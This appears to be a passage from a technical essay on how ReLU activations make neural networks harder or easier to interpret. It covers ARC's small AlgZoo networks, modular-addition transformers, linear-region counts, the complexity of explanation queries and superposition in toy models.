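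ARC considered a case-by-case account of the 32-parameter network too long to be adequate. The researchers shortened it by using approximate symmetries in the weights. Roughly, if two cases are near mirror images, one analysis can cover both. They also built an improved version of the network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

### Inside the 432-parameter network

ARC could not go through the largest of these networks case by case, so its researchers looked for hidden units with recognisable jobs. They found five. After some rescaling, four of them approximately follow these rules, in which the right-hand sides use the values from the previous step:

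- unit 2 ← ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4);
- unit 4 ← ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4);
- unit 6 ← ReLU(unit 2 − x);
- unit 7 ← ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 − x).

Suppose that the sequence begins 6, 9, 4, 7.

| After reading | 6 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Unit 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Units 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far (or zero, if every number is negative). Unit 7 gives the gap between that number and the latest one. Unit 6 gives the same gap but ignores the number just before the latest when finding the largest. After the network reads 4, unit 7 is at 5 and unit 6 is at 2. They differ because unit 6 ignores 9, the largest number so far. The largest of the remaining numbers is 4 + 2 = 6, which is the second-largest so far. Unit 5 works like unit 6 but ignores the number two places before the latest.

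ARC extended this idea to a handmade network that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn. The handmade network is 99% accurate, but it has 22 hidden units, while the trained network has 16. Most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to handmade ones. The rules for the five units are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated units.

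Readers of ARC's post have since explained more of the network. One described the behaviour of four units in terms of the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Keane sorted the units into groups, including "comparators" and "wave neurons", and found that removing almost any unit greatly reduced the network's accuracy. Setting every number except the two largest to zero raised accuracy to 100%. The network's mistakes therefore come from the other eight numbers, which should not affect the answer, and this is the kind of interaction that worries Zerilli.

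With only two non-zero numbers, it is fairly predictable which ReLUs are on at each step. Keane could then combine the steps into a single linear formula, but that formula is different for each of the 90 arrangements of the two numbers.

### The same network without ReLUs

If the ReLUs are removed from the 432-parameter network, its outputs become

Σ W_oh W_hh^(9−t) W_hi x_t,

where t runs from 0 to 9. Each product of matrices is a column of ten numbers, and the ten columns together make a 10 × 10 table. Every entry gives the effect of one number in the sequence on one output, whatever the other numbers are. Calculating an answer takes 100 multiplications. The original network takes 2,880, or four hours at five seconds each.

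The linear version is much easier to describe, but no linear model can do the task. In both (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), the second-largest number is in the second position. In (2, 1, 1.5), which is halfway between them, it is in the third. A linear model's outputs for the halfway sequence are the averages of its outputs for the other two. If its second output is correctly the highest for both of those, it will also be the highest for the halfway sequence, which is wrong. Adding seven very low numbers to each sequence extends the argument to sequences of ten numbers.

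The network is harder to explain than its linear version, but it also does a harder task. A non-linear method need not be hard to understand. Finding the second-largest number requires non-linearity, but a programmer can do it with a few lines of code that go through the list and keep track of the two largest numbers so far. The network is hard to understand because of how training arranged its computation. ReLUs make that arrangement possible, because without them any weights that training produced would reduce to the same kind of table.

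### How much an expert should be able to say

One objection to using AlgZoo as evidence of opacity is that ARC's standard is very strict. ARC wants to estimate a network's accuracy by deduction from its weights, without assuming that the tested inputs are typical of the rest. The estimate should be as good as one from random sampling with the same computing power. Sampling is hard to beat, since testing the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random sequences would give its accuracy with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points.

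People can often say why something happened without being able to calculate how often it happens. A mechanic may know that a worn belt caused a breakdown without knowing what share of such belts will fail this year. ARC is less interested in human understanding than in explanations that an algorithm can use. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows these explanations to be as large and incomprehensible to people as the network itself. A network could therefore fail ARC's test even if people understand it reasonably well, or pass without anyone understanding it.

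But the 432-parameter network also does badly by Søgaard's more relaxed standard, which requires only that experts can explain its outputs on inspection. ARC's researchers could explain what five units do, but not how all 16 together produce an answer. Keane's analysis covers more of the network, though it is clearest when eight of the ten numbers are zero. Both analyses took far more than an inspection. ARC's demand for an accuracy estimate also has merit, since saying only that the network compares the largest numbers does not explain why it is wrong nearly 5% of the time.

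By its own standard, ARC has made progress mostly on other networks. According to a later overview by one ARC researcher, ARC's methods can beat sampling for networks with random weights, but its researchers do not yet fully understand how to identify the structure that training creates in any non-trivial case. ARC has also started a public contest on networks with random weights.

A defender of Søgaard could still say that 432 parameters are too many for the network to count as small, especially as it uses most of them ten times. That would imply that a few hundred parameters can make a model too large to understand, but researchers have explained much larger networks quite well.

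### Networks that do clock arithmetic

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do it on a 59-hour clock. They found two methods that people can follow. Both represent each number as a point on a circle.

The "clock" method, which Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, adds the angles of the two points. This requires multiplication, because

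cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v.

A component called attention can do the multiplying. When Zhong and colleagues kept attention constant, the network used a method they call "pizza", which finds the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 2 and 4 and of 1 and 5 both lie towards 3, while the midpoint of 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, so the network has to find the line through the centre and the midpoint, and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Ignoring the side requires an absolute value, which two ReLUs can compute.

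The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the pairs have different sums (8 and 10). The network partly avoids this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Some other networks used more complicated methods that did not involve circles.

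These explanations left out how the ReLU layer did its part. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, examined this in pizza networks with 512 ReLU units and roughly 200,000 parameters. They split the activation function in two:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The linear half, z/2, was easy to summarise. For each possible answer, it adds a score for the first number to a score for the second, and all the scores fit in a table. But adding separate scores for the two numbers is not enough to do modular addition, for much the same reason that an additive model cannot label Søgaard's coloured blocks. The network needs the absolute-value half to get the right answers, and that half was much harder to explain.

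Yip and colleagues found that the units together estimate the area under a curve. Each unit contributes one thin rectangle. With infinitely many units, the total for a candidate answer c would be

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and k sets the order of the numbers around the circle. The right-hand side is highest when c is the correct answer. From this explanation, they could guarantee that the relative error of the estimate was below 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the circle, without trying every input. The real error was only 0.03 to 0.05. So they had found what the layer does but could not fully explain why it does it so accurately.

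These networks have over 400 times as many parameters as the one ARC failed to explain, yet experts can say much more about why they give their answers. Most of the 512 units do the same job at different angles, so one description covers nearly all of them. In ARC's network, 16 units seem to do several different jobs and depend heavily on one another. Neither the parameter count nor the activation function captures this difference, since all of these networks use ReLU and the more easily explained ones are larger.

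### Too many explanations

Researchers still disagree about how best to describe the modular-addition networks. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza are versions of one method, which resembles identifying a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly suggests that the networks take different routes to the same geometric calculation. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks whose weights follow square waves instead of smooth ones. These accounts differ mostly in their level of detail, so they can all be true.

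Sometimes explanations of the same network are incompatible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every part, and they found 85 parts that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own. The units in each part could be interpreted as steps of logic, such as AND and OR, in an average of about 536 ways that fit how the units behaved. This gave more than 45,000 explanations, most of which contradicted one another.

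When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations of this kind rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number.

The XOR network is still transparent in one sense, because it has only four basic inputs and an expert can trace the arithmetic for each. But there may be no single correct account of which logical steps it uses. Deep linear networks have a milder form of this problem. Their individual weights can vary too, but they multiply out to one matrix, which is a complete summary that everyone can agree on. The nearest equivalent for a ReLU network is a list of its linear pieces, which is just as definite but can be far longer.

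## How non-linearity multiplies the cases to check

A ReLU network applies a single linear formula to all inputs that switch on the same units, but may apply different formulas to inputs that switch on different units. Aytekin uses this property to translate networks into trees.

Suppose a bank measures income and debt in units of 10,000 and gives each applicant the score

2 · ReLU(income − debt) − ReLU(debt − 4).

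With two units, there are four combinations of on and off.

| Units that are on | Applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|
| neither | debt at least as high as income, and at most 4 | 0 |
| the first | debt below income, and at most 4 | 2 · income − 2 · debt |
| the second | debt at least as high as income, and above 4 | 4 − debt |
| both | debt below income, and above 4 | 2 · income − 3 · debt + 4 |

Without the ReLUs, the formula in the last row would apply to everybody.

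Each extra ReLU can double the number of on/off combinations. The AlgZoo network with 432 parameters applies 16 ReLUs at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, although many of them may never occur.

### Folding an interval ten times

The number of linear pieces can grow very fast in a deep network. Take the function

t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½)

for x between 0 and 1. It doubles x up to ½, and after that it equals 2 − 2x, so its graph looks like a tent. In effect, it folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its original length. The numbers 0.3 and 0.7 land on the same spot, 0.6.

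If the output goes into a second copy of t, the graph has two tents and four linear pieces, because t maps each half of the original interval onto the whole interval. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies make a network with 20 hidden units, 60 weights and biases, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces. With identity activations, which pass every number on unchanged, each copy computes 2 − 2x, and all ten together compute a single linear piece, 1,024x − 682.

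*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes deep networks in general as folding their inputs. Later layers act in the same way on all the parts of the input that earlier layers have folded together, much as one cut through folded paper makes several holes. A network with a single hidden layer cannot reuse computation this way. With one input, each of its hidden units adds at most one bend, so it would need at least 1,023 units to match the ten tents.

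A complete list of the network's formulas has 1,024 rows, but "fold ten times" describes the function fully. A shortcut for computing the output is to multiply x by 1,024 and find the distance to the nearest even whole number. For x = 0.3, that gives 307.2, which is 0.8 away from 308, so the output is 0.8. Despite its many pieces, the network is tiny if size is measured by the length of the shortest description.

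Piece counts are therefore a poor measure of opacity, though some researchers have based measures of interpretability on them. In *Understanding Interpretability by generalized distillation in Supervised Classification*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2021) define how well a known model can explain an unknown one. They approximate a model's "entropy" as c^C, where c is the number of classes it can assign and C is roughly its number of pieces, and compare the entropies of the two models. With two classes, a known network with 512 pieces would explain only about 1 part in 2⁵¹² of a network with 1,024. Yet these are the piece counts for nine and ten folds, and someone who understands nine folds also understands ten. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately leave human understanding out of their definition, so their measure cannot show whether a person would find a network opaque.

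### How many pieces real networks have

Since each piece corresponds to a combination of units that are on, a network with N hidden units has at most 2^N pieces. Montúfar and colleagues also give the exact maximum for a single hidden layer with n units and d inputs:

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. For 20 units, the maximum is 21 pieces with one input, 211 with two, and 1,048,576 with 20 or more. So the number of inputs matters as well as the number of units. Depth helps most when there are few inputs. According to *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a shallow network can have more pieces than a deep one with equally many units if there are more inputs than units.

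These are maximums, and a network may have far fewer pieces. If all its weights are zero, it has one. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that in a network with random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a line through the space of inputs is proportional to the number of units, whatever the depth. This is roughly because a unit's weighted sum usually crosses zero only a few times along the line, so each unit adds a few bends instead of doubling the number of pieces.

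They then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with accuracies of 95% to 98%, and counted the pieces along lines through training images. The count started close to the number of units, dipped early in training, rose again, and stayed close to its starting value throughout. For three layers of 64 units, this would mean around 200 pieces on a line, compared with a theoretical maximum of 65³ = 274,625.

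Hanin and Rolnick also show how fragile extreme cases are. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network much like the ten tents, it lost most of its pieces. Montúfar and colleagues point out that sufficiently small changes to the weights leave every piece in place, but if the pieces are very narrow, the changes may have to be very small.

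The total number of pieces can be large even if each line crosses only a modest number, because the digit images have 784 pixels and so there are many directions in which to draw a line. However, later measurements suggest that the pieces of trained networks are less varied than one would expect from their number. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes an analysis of trained networks in which many neighbouring pieces had similar formulas. According to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), Humayun and colleagues found that the number of pieces near the training data drops sharply late in training, and that networks in which this happens tend to compute simpler functions.

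### The exact formula for one input

Finding the piece that applies to a particular input doesn't require listing all the pieces. In the method Montúfar and colleagues describe, you run the network on the input, note which units are on, replace the weights into all the other units with zeros, and multiply the layers together. The resulting formula has one weight for each input variable and a constant. It is exact, whereas many explanation methods approximate a network near an input.

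For an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, only the first unit of the bank's network is on, so the formula is 2 · income − 2 · debt and the score is 4. The applicant can see from this formula that a small increase in debt would lower the score by twice that amount.

But the formula does not include the limits within which it holds. If the applicant's debt rises to 4.5, the formula gives a score of 1, while the network gives 0.5, because the second unit has switched on. The omission is worse for an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 3. Both units are off, so both weights are zero and neither income nor debt seems to matter, yet this applicant would score 2 with an income of 4.

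We can also write down where a formula applies, since each unit contributes one inequality. For a network with 192 hidden units that reads digit images, stating this exactly takes 192 inequalities with 784 weights each, or about 150,000 numbers. The region is also small. Hanin and Rolnick measured how far an input typically lies from the nearest boundary between pieces and found a distance between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. An input to this network would therefore be less than 0.01 from a boundary on average. Crossing one boundary usually switches only one unit, so the formula may barely change, but working out what would happen to a rather different image means crossing many boundaries.

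*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for finding every formula. It lists the same cases as Aytekin's decision tree, layer by layer, and discards the impossible ones as it goes. A network with three inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units could have on the order of 100⁶, or a trillion, pieces.

### Questions about a decision

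Most people who want an explanation do not want a trillion formulas. They have a narrower question, such as what they would have to change to get a loan. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is for a computer to answer four such questions about models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output:

- Minimum change: can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision?
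- Smallest sufficient reason: are there k or fewer inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs are?
- Checking a reason: does a given set of inputs guarantee the decision?
- Counting completions: if some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes?

All four are easy to work through for a small linear model. Suppose a bank gives 4 points for a job, 2 for owning a home and 3 for a guarantor, takes off 5 for a past default, and approves anyone with at least 3 points. An applicant with a job and a home, no guarantor and no default has 6 points. Of the possible changes, a default would lower the score most, to 1, so one change is enough to reverse the decision. Having a job and no default is a sufficient reason for approval, because it guarantees at least 4 points whatever the other answers are. No single answer guarantees approval, so no sufficient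 reason is smaller. If only the job is fixed, five of the eight ways to fill in the other answers lead to approval.

One method answers the first three questions for a linear model of any size. It ranks the inputs by how much they support the decision and starts with the strongest. In a ReLU network, inputs can interact, so the ranking may change each time an input changes.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
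|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which usually makes a problem manageable. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would provide one for every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP). Co-NP-complete problems are equally hard, but a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is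 "no" instead of "yes". Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still, and #P-complete problems require counting solutions.

Networks are hard to check because ReLUs can do logic. If inputs are 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes "and", which weighted sums alone cannot do. Any logical formula can therefore be turned into a network of similar size, so some questions about networks are notoriously hard questions about logic.

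Counting completions exactly is as hard for linear models as for networks. But Barceló and colleagues show that an algorithm can efficiently approximate the count for a linear model, and can efficiently find it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can efficiently do either for networks.

Trees are also non-linear, yet three of the four questions are easy to answer for them, which is evidence that non-linearity alone does not make the questions hard. But rewriting a network as a tree does not make the questions easy, because the tree may be exponentially larger than the network.

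Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow networks with deep ones. The classes in the table don't distinguish the two, because the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. The comparison instead uses parameterized complexity, a finer theory of whether a problem becomes easier when some quantity is small, in this case the number of inputs to change. By this standard, finding a minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, and there are similar gaps at greater depths. The proof assumes that the weights have few digits and that the W(Maj) hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes, does not collapse. It does not show that every extra layer makes the problem harder.

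### Hardness with very few inputs

Such questions can be hard even when a network takes only one number as input. Froese and colleagues studied a simpler question, whether any input makes a ReLU network's output positive. They proved that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) for these one-input networks, provided there is no limit on the number of layers.

The proof encodes many choices as the digits of one number, as 472 encodes 4, 7 and 2. The early layers extract the digits one by one, and the later layers check whether those choices solve a logic problem. Extracting a digit requires an approximate step function that rises from 0 to 1 over a short distance, which two ReLUs can provide but a linear layer cannot.

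Limiting the depth doesn't make the problem easy either if the number of inputs can grow. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verifying that the output never exceeds a given limit is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. Brute force takes polynomial time only if the number of layers and the number of inputs are both fixed, and the exponent grows with their product.

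The one-input result is a problem for neural additive models, since a small network computes each input's curve. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies several of Barceló and colleagues' questions for additive models. If each input has only a few possible values, the first three questions are easy however the curves are computed. If the inputs can be any number in a range, those questions stay easy for splines, which are curves made of a few explicit polynomial pieces, but become hard for curves computed by ReLU networks. Answering them requires finding the highest and lowest points of each curve, and a deep network's curve can have exponentially many pieces to search.

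The difficulty affects people as well as computers, even though these models have no interactions between inputs and a person can look at a graph of each curve, because a graph can mislead. If someone plots the ten-tent function at 513 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1, every point is at zero and the graph looks like a flat line, although the function rises to 1 between each pair of neighbouring points. Curves from real additive models are probably much smoother than this, but no one can confirm this from a graph alone.

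Exact verification remains hard under random noise, even though noise flattened Hanin and Rolnick's sawtooth. Soltanalian's *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) considers networks in which every weight and bias receives a small random change. According to Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), the paper shows that no method that always gives the right answer can verify these networks in polynomial time on average, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP.

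Wurm also makes the most direct comparison between activation functions. Researchers had already studied questions such as whether two networks compute the same function and whether a network's outputs stay within certain limits. Both of these are co-NP-complete with ReLUs, whereas with identity activations, all the previously studied questions of this kind take polynomial time. The networks can have the same layout and number of weights, so here the activation function does make the difference, but only as the networks grow. With two hidden units, all of these questions are easy with either activation function.

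### Unproven assumptions

These problems have been proven NP-complete, but whether they lack fast algorithms depends on conjectures, one of which was disproved in October 2026. That conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all hold at once. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a faster algorithm discovered by AI. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions, in a time of 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n.

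| Claim | Conjecture it relies on | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum changes are harder to find for ReLU networks than for linear models or trees | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
| Smallest sufficient reasons are harder to find for networks than for trees | NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ | unaffected |
| Minimum changes are harder to find for much deeper networks | the W(Maj) hierarchy does not collapse | not refuted |
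| With one hidden layer, the power of the network's size in the running time must grow with the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1], a conjecture in parameterized complexity | not refuted, but no longer follows from the hypothesis |
| Going through all the linear pieces is close to the best possible method | Exponential Time Hypothesis | lost its support |

Froese and colleagues had derived the last claim from a bound on how fast anyone can find a clique, a group of points that are all connected to one another. That bound relied on the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that such consequences may still be true even though the hypothesis is false. Nobody has found a much faster way to check a neural network's pieces, but researchers can no longer use the hypothesis to argue that none exists.

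The new algorithms are also far slower than polynomial time, and they do not speed up every NP problem. Fortnow's example is the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Whether the algorithms help to explain neural networks depends on how many variables it takes to translate questions about the networks into 3-SAT.

### Hard for a computer and hard for a person

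All these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that some networks of each kind become very hard to analyse as they grow, not that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for the properties that determine how hard models are to analyse in practice. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) takes this approach with several kinds of model, and notes that a question that is intractable in general can become manageable if the explanation is short or the model is simple in some respect. For ReLU networks, Froese and colleagues doubt that there is an easy way to make the problem manageable. With one hidden layer, it stays hard even if each unit has only a few, fairly small weights.

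With that caveat, the results suggest that non-linearity and size together make these questions hard. An algorithm can easily answer most of them for a large linear model or a tiny ReLU network. The questions become hard when a network has ReLUs and can also grow in depth or in the number of inputs. The theorems are about ReLU networks, so they do not automatically apply to most language models.

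Computing time is also different from human understanding, as Barceló and colleagues stress. A network that folds its input ten times has over a thousand cases but can be explained in three words. Conversely, a linear model with 10,000 yes-or-no inputs might approve anyone with at least 5,000 yeses. A computer can find the smallest sufficient reason for an approval in well under a second, but that reason is a list of 5,000 answers.

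## How non-linearity shapes what hidden units represent

Both hidden units in the bank's network have an obvious meaning, one measuring how far income exceeds debt and the other how far debt exceeds 40,000. A person can follow such a network step by step. In most trained networks, nobody can label the units this way because what they represent does not match human concepts. Mann and colleagues call this foreign representation and count it as another source of opacity. Activation functions can make this mismatch worse, but they can also make units easier to interpret.

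### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how an activation function can make it worse. They call the properties of the input that a network represents "features". A floppy ear, for instance, helps to tell dog breeds apart but is absent from most pictures. Their networks squeeze n features into a smaller number of hidden values, m, and then try to recover all n:

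x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The hidden values are Wx. Each column of W is the direction in which the hidden values move when one feature increases. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature back along the same direction in which it stored it. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained linear networks, which leave out the ReLU.

Elhage and colleagues used artificial features, each of which was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training penalized errors on some features more than errors on others. With 20 features and five hidden dimensions, the linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same when all the features were always present, but it stored more features as they became rarer. They call this superposition, meaning that a network stores more features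 than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap.

A ReLU network with five input features and two hidden values stored two of the features when all five were always present, and four when each was absent 80% of the time. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

Suppose the pentagon is regular, each direction has length 1, and only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. Each feature's output then starts as the cosine of the angle between its direction and feature 1's.

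| Output for | Feature 1 | Features 2 and 5 (its neighbours) | Features 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bias | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| After a bias of −0.309 | 0.691 | 0 | −1.118 |
| After the ReLU | 0.691 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is right except that feature 1 has shrunk. Without the ReLU, no choice of bias could remove the interference, because the bias is the same for every input, while the interference at feature 2 is 0.309 when feature 1 is present and −0.809 when feature 4 is.

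Longer directions can only partly make up for the shrinkage. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, a feature value of 1 comes back as exactly 1, but a value of 0.5 comes back as 0.28.

The pentagon can fail badly when two features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present with a value of 1, the network with the bias of −0.309 outputs zero for both and 0.309 for feature 2, which is absent. This matters little if features are rare. When each is present 10% of the time, two or more of the five occur together in only 8% of inputs, compared with 81% when each is present half the time.

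The hidden units are hard to interpret even in this tiny network. If the direction of feature 1 lies along the first unit's axis, that unit holds

x₁ + 0.309x₂ − 0.809x₃ − 0.809x₄ + 0.309x₅.

If the features were a floppy ear, a wheel, a face, a window and a horizontal edge, no human concept would match this mixture. A value of 0.309 could come from a wheel, an edge or a faint ear. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Anyone who knows the five directions can decode the two units together, but in a real network researchers have to estimate the directions. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of estimated directions can reproduce the hidden values accurately and still not be the directions the network uses.

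### Rare features, narrow layers and ReLU

In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval says that people can't match parts of a network to features of the world because networks combine non-linearity, many layers, polysemantic units and a huge surplus of parameters. In the toy networks, we can look at non-linearity more or less separately.

Without a ReLU, a network gains nothing by storing more features than it has hidden units if the features are uncorrelated. Suppose a network has two hidden units and five equally important features, and ignoring a feature adds an error of 1. Storing two features and ignoring three gives an error of 3. Storing all five in a pentagon with directions of length 1 gives an error of 7.5, because the features interfere with each other. Shorter directions can reduce this to 3, but then each feature is recovered at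 40% of its value, mixed with the others. No linear arrangement has an error below 3, and if the features differ in importance, it is best to store only the two most important.

Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which a single hidden value, h = x₁ − x₂, stores two on/off features. ReLU(h) recovers x₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂, except when both features are on and cancel out. If each is on 5% of the time, the ReLUs recover about 95% of the variation in each feature. The best linear formula recovers 50%, however rare the features are.

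The overlap comes from a linear step, since the hidden values are weighted sums. The later ReLU makes the overlap worthwhile by removing most of the interference. So an activation function can affect what units elsewhere in the network represent.

Features that tend to occur together can usefully share directions even without a ReLU. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress and recover lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so the presence of one is evidence for the other, and interference between them helps if their directions are close. In a network with 1,000 hidden values, the months formed a circle. With 200 hidden values, words clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened with 800 hidden values but came back when training also penalised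 large weights.

Prieto and colleagues also compared linear and ReLU networks on 12 artificial features with a circular pattern of correlations. The linear network arranged the features in a circle, and so did the ReLU network when it had fewer than six hidden values. With six to ten, the ReLU network instead arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, an arrangement that relies on the ReLU to remove negative interference. With 12, each feature had its own direction. Features can therefore overlap without non-linearity, but non-linearity changes how they overlap and allows uncorrelated features to share space.

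A ReLU, rare features and a narrow layer also don't guarantee that units will be mixed. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden ReLU units to compute the absolute values of 100 features, so the networks had to compute something new as well as store their inputs. At two units per feature, as in the earlier network for |x|, 40 units could handle only 20 features. As the features became rarer, more units helped compute several absolute values each, until all of them did.

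Shi and colleagues describe a less clear-cut series of experiments, in which a network with 50 ReLU units had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rare features. At first the network seemed to do better than if it had computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Later work found that the task had accidentally included some linear mixing of the features. Without that mixing, the advantage disappeared, and the network computed half of the features and ignored the others. But when training penalised the fourth power of each error instead of its square, which gives large errors much more weight, the network spread each feature over five to seven units. The amount of mixing in the hidden units thus depends on the training loss, as well as on the activation function, the rarity of the features and the width of the layer.

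### Units with no fixed meaning

In a linear network, single hidden units have no fixed meaning at all. Suppose one unit holds income, another holds debt, and the output is 2 · income − 3 · debt. The network could just as well have one unit for income plus debt and another for income minus debt, because

−0.5 · (income + debt) + 2.5 · (income − debt) = 2 · income − 3 · debt.

More generally, if R is any table of numbers that can be inverted,

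W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁).

The first layer uses R to mix the hidden values, and the second layer undoes the mixing. The network still computes the same function, so its behaviour doesn't make one set of units more correct than another.

ReLUs remove most of this freedom. If each unit in the example has a ReLU, an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 5 scores −11 with the first pair of units. With the second pair, the unit for income minus debt outputs 0, so the score is −3.5. According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the only changes of coordinates that ReLU allows in general are reordering the units and rescaling them by positive amounts. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that rescaling works because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving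 its outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that GELU and the sigmoid also allow at most reordering and rescaling. Neither change affects which property of the input a unit responds to.

However, if a unit's weighted sum is positive for every input, its ReLU leaves the sum unchanged, and the unit can mix with other such units as in a linear network. Elhage and colleagues found that when a task did not need hidden ReLUs, training made the biases positive, which kept the sums positive.

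Activation functions seem to encourage features to line up with units, although a fixed set of units is not necessarily a meaningful one. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this effect with activation functions that single out directions other than those of the individual units, while minimising other influences. According to a follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), representations in those tests tended to line up with the directions that the activation function singled out, and the alignment moved when those directions moved.

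Both effects of ReLU appear in another experiment by Elhage and colleagues, which used ten features and five hidden units, each with a ReLU. They trained 1,000 networks at each level of feature rarity and examined the best one from each level. When features were present at least half the time, each unit represented a single feature, and a person could read the weights directly. When features were present 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of units. Five units can form ten pairs, so if each feature has its own pair, every unit helps represent four features.

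Polysemantic units can arise without superposition. If two features lie along perpendicular directions, each aligned with one unit, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features, even though the directions remain perpendicular. Shi and colleagues also cite work in which random initial weights led one unit to represent several features, even though there were enough units for all of them. They report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in real trained networks.

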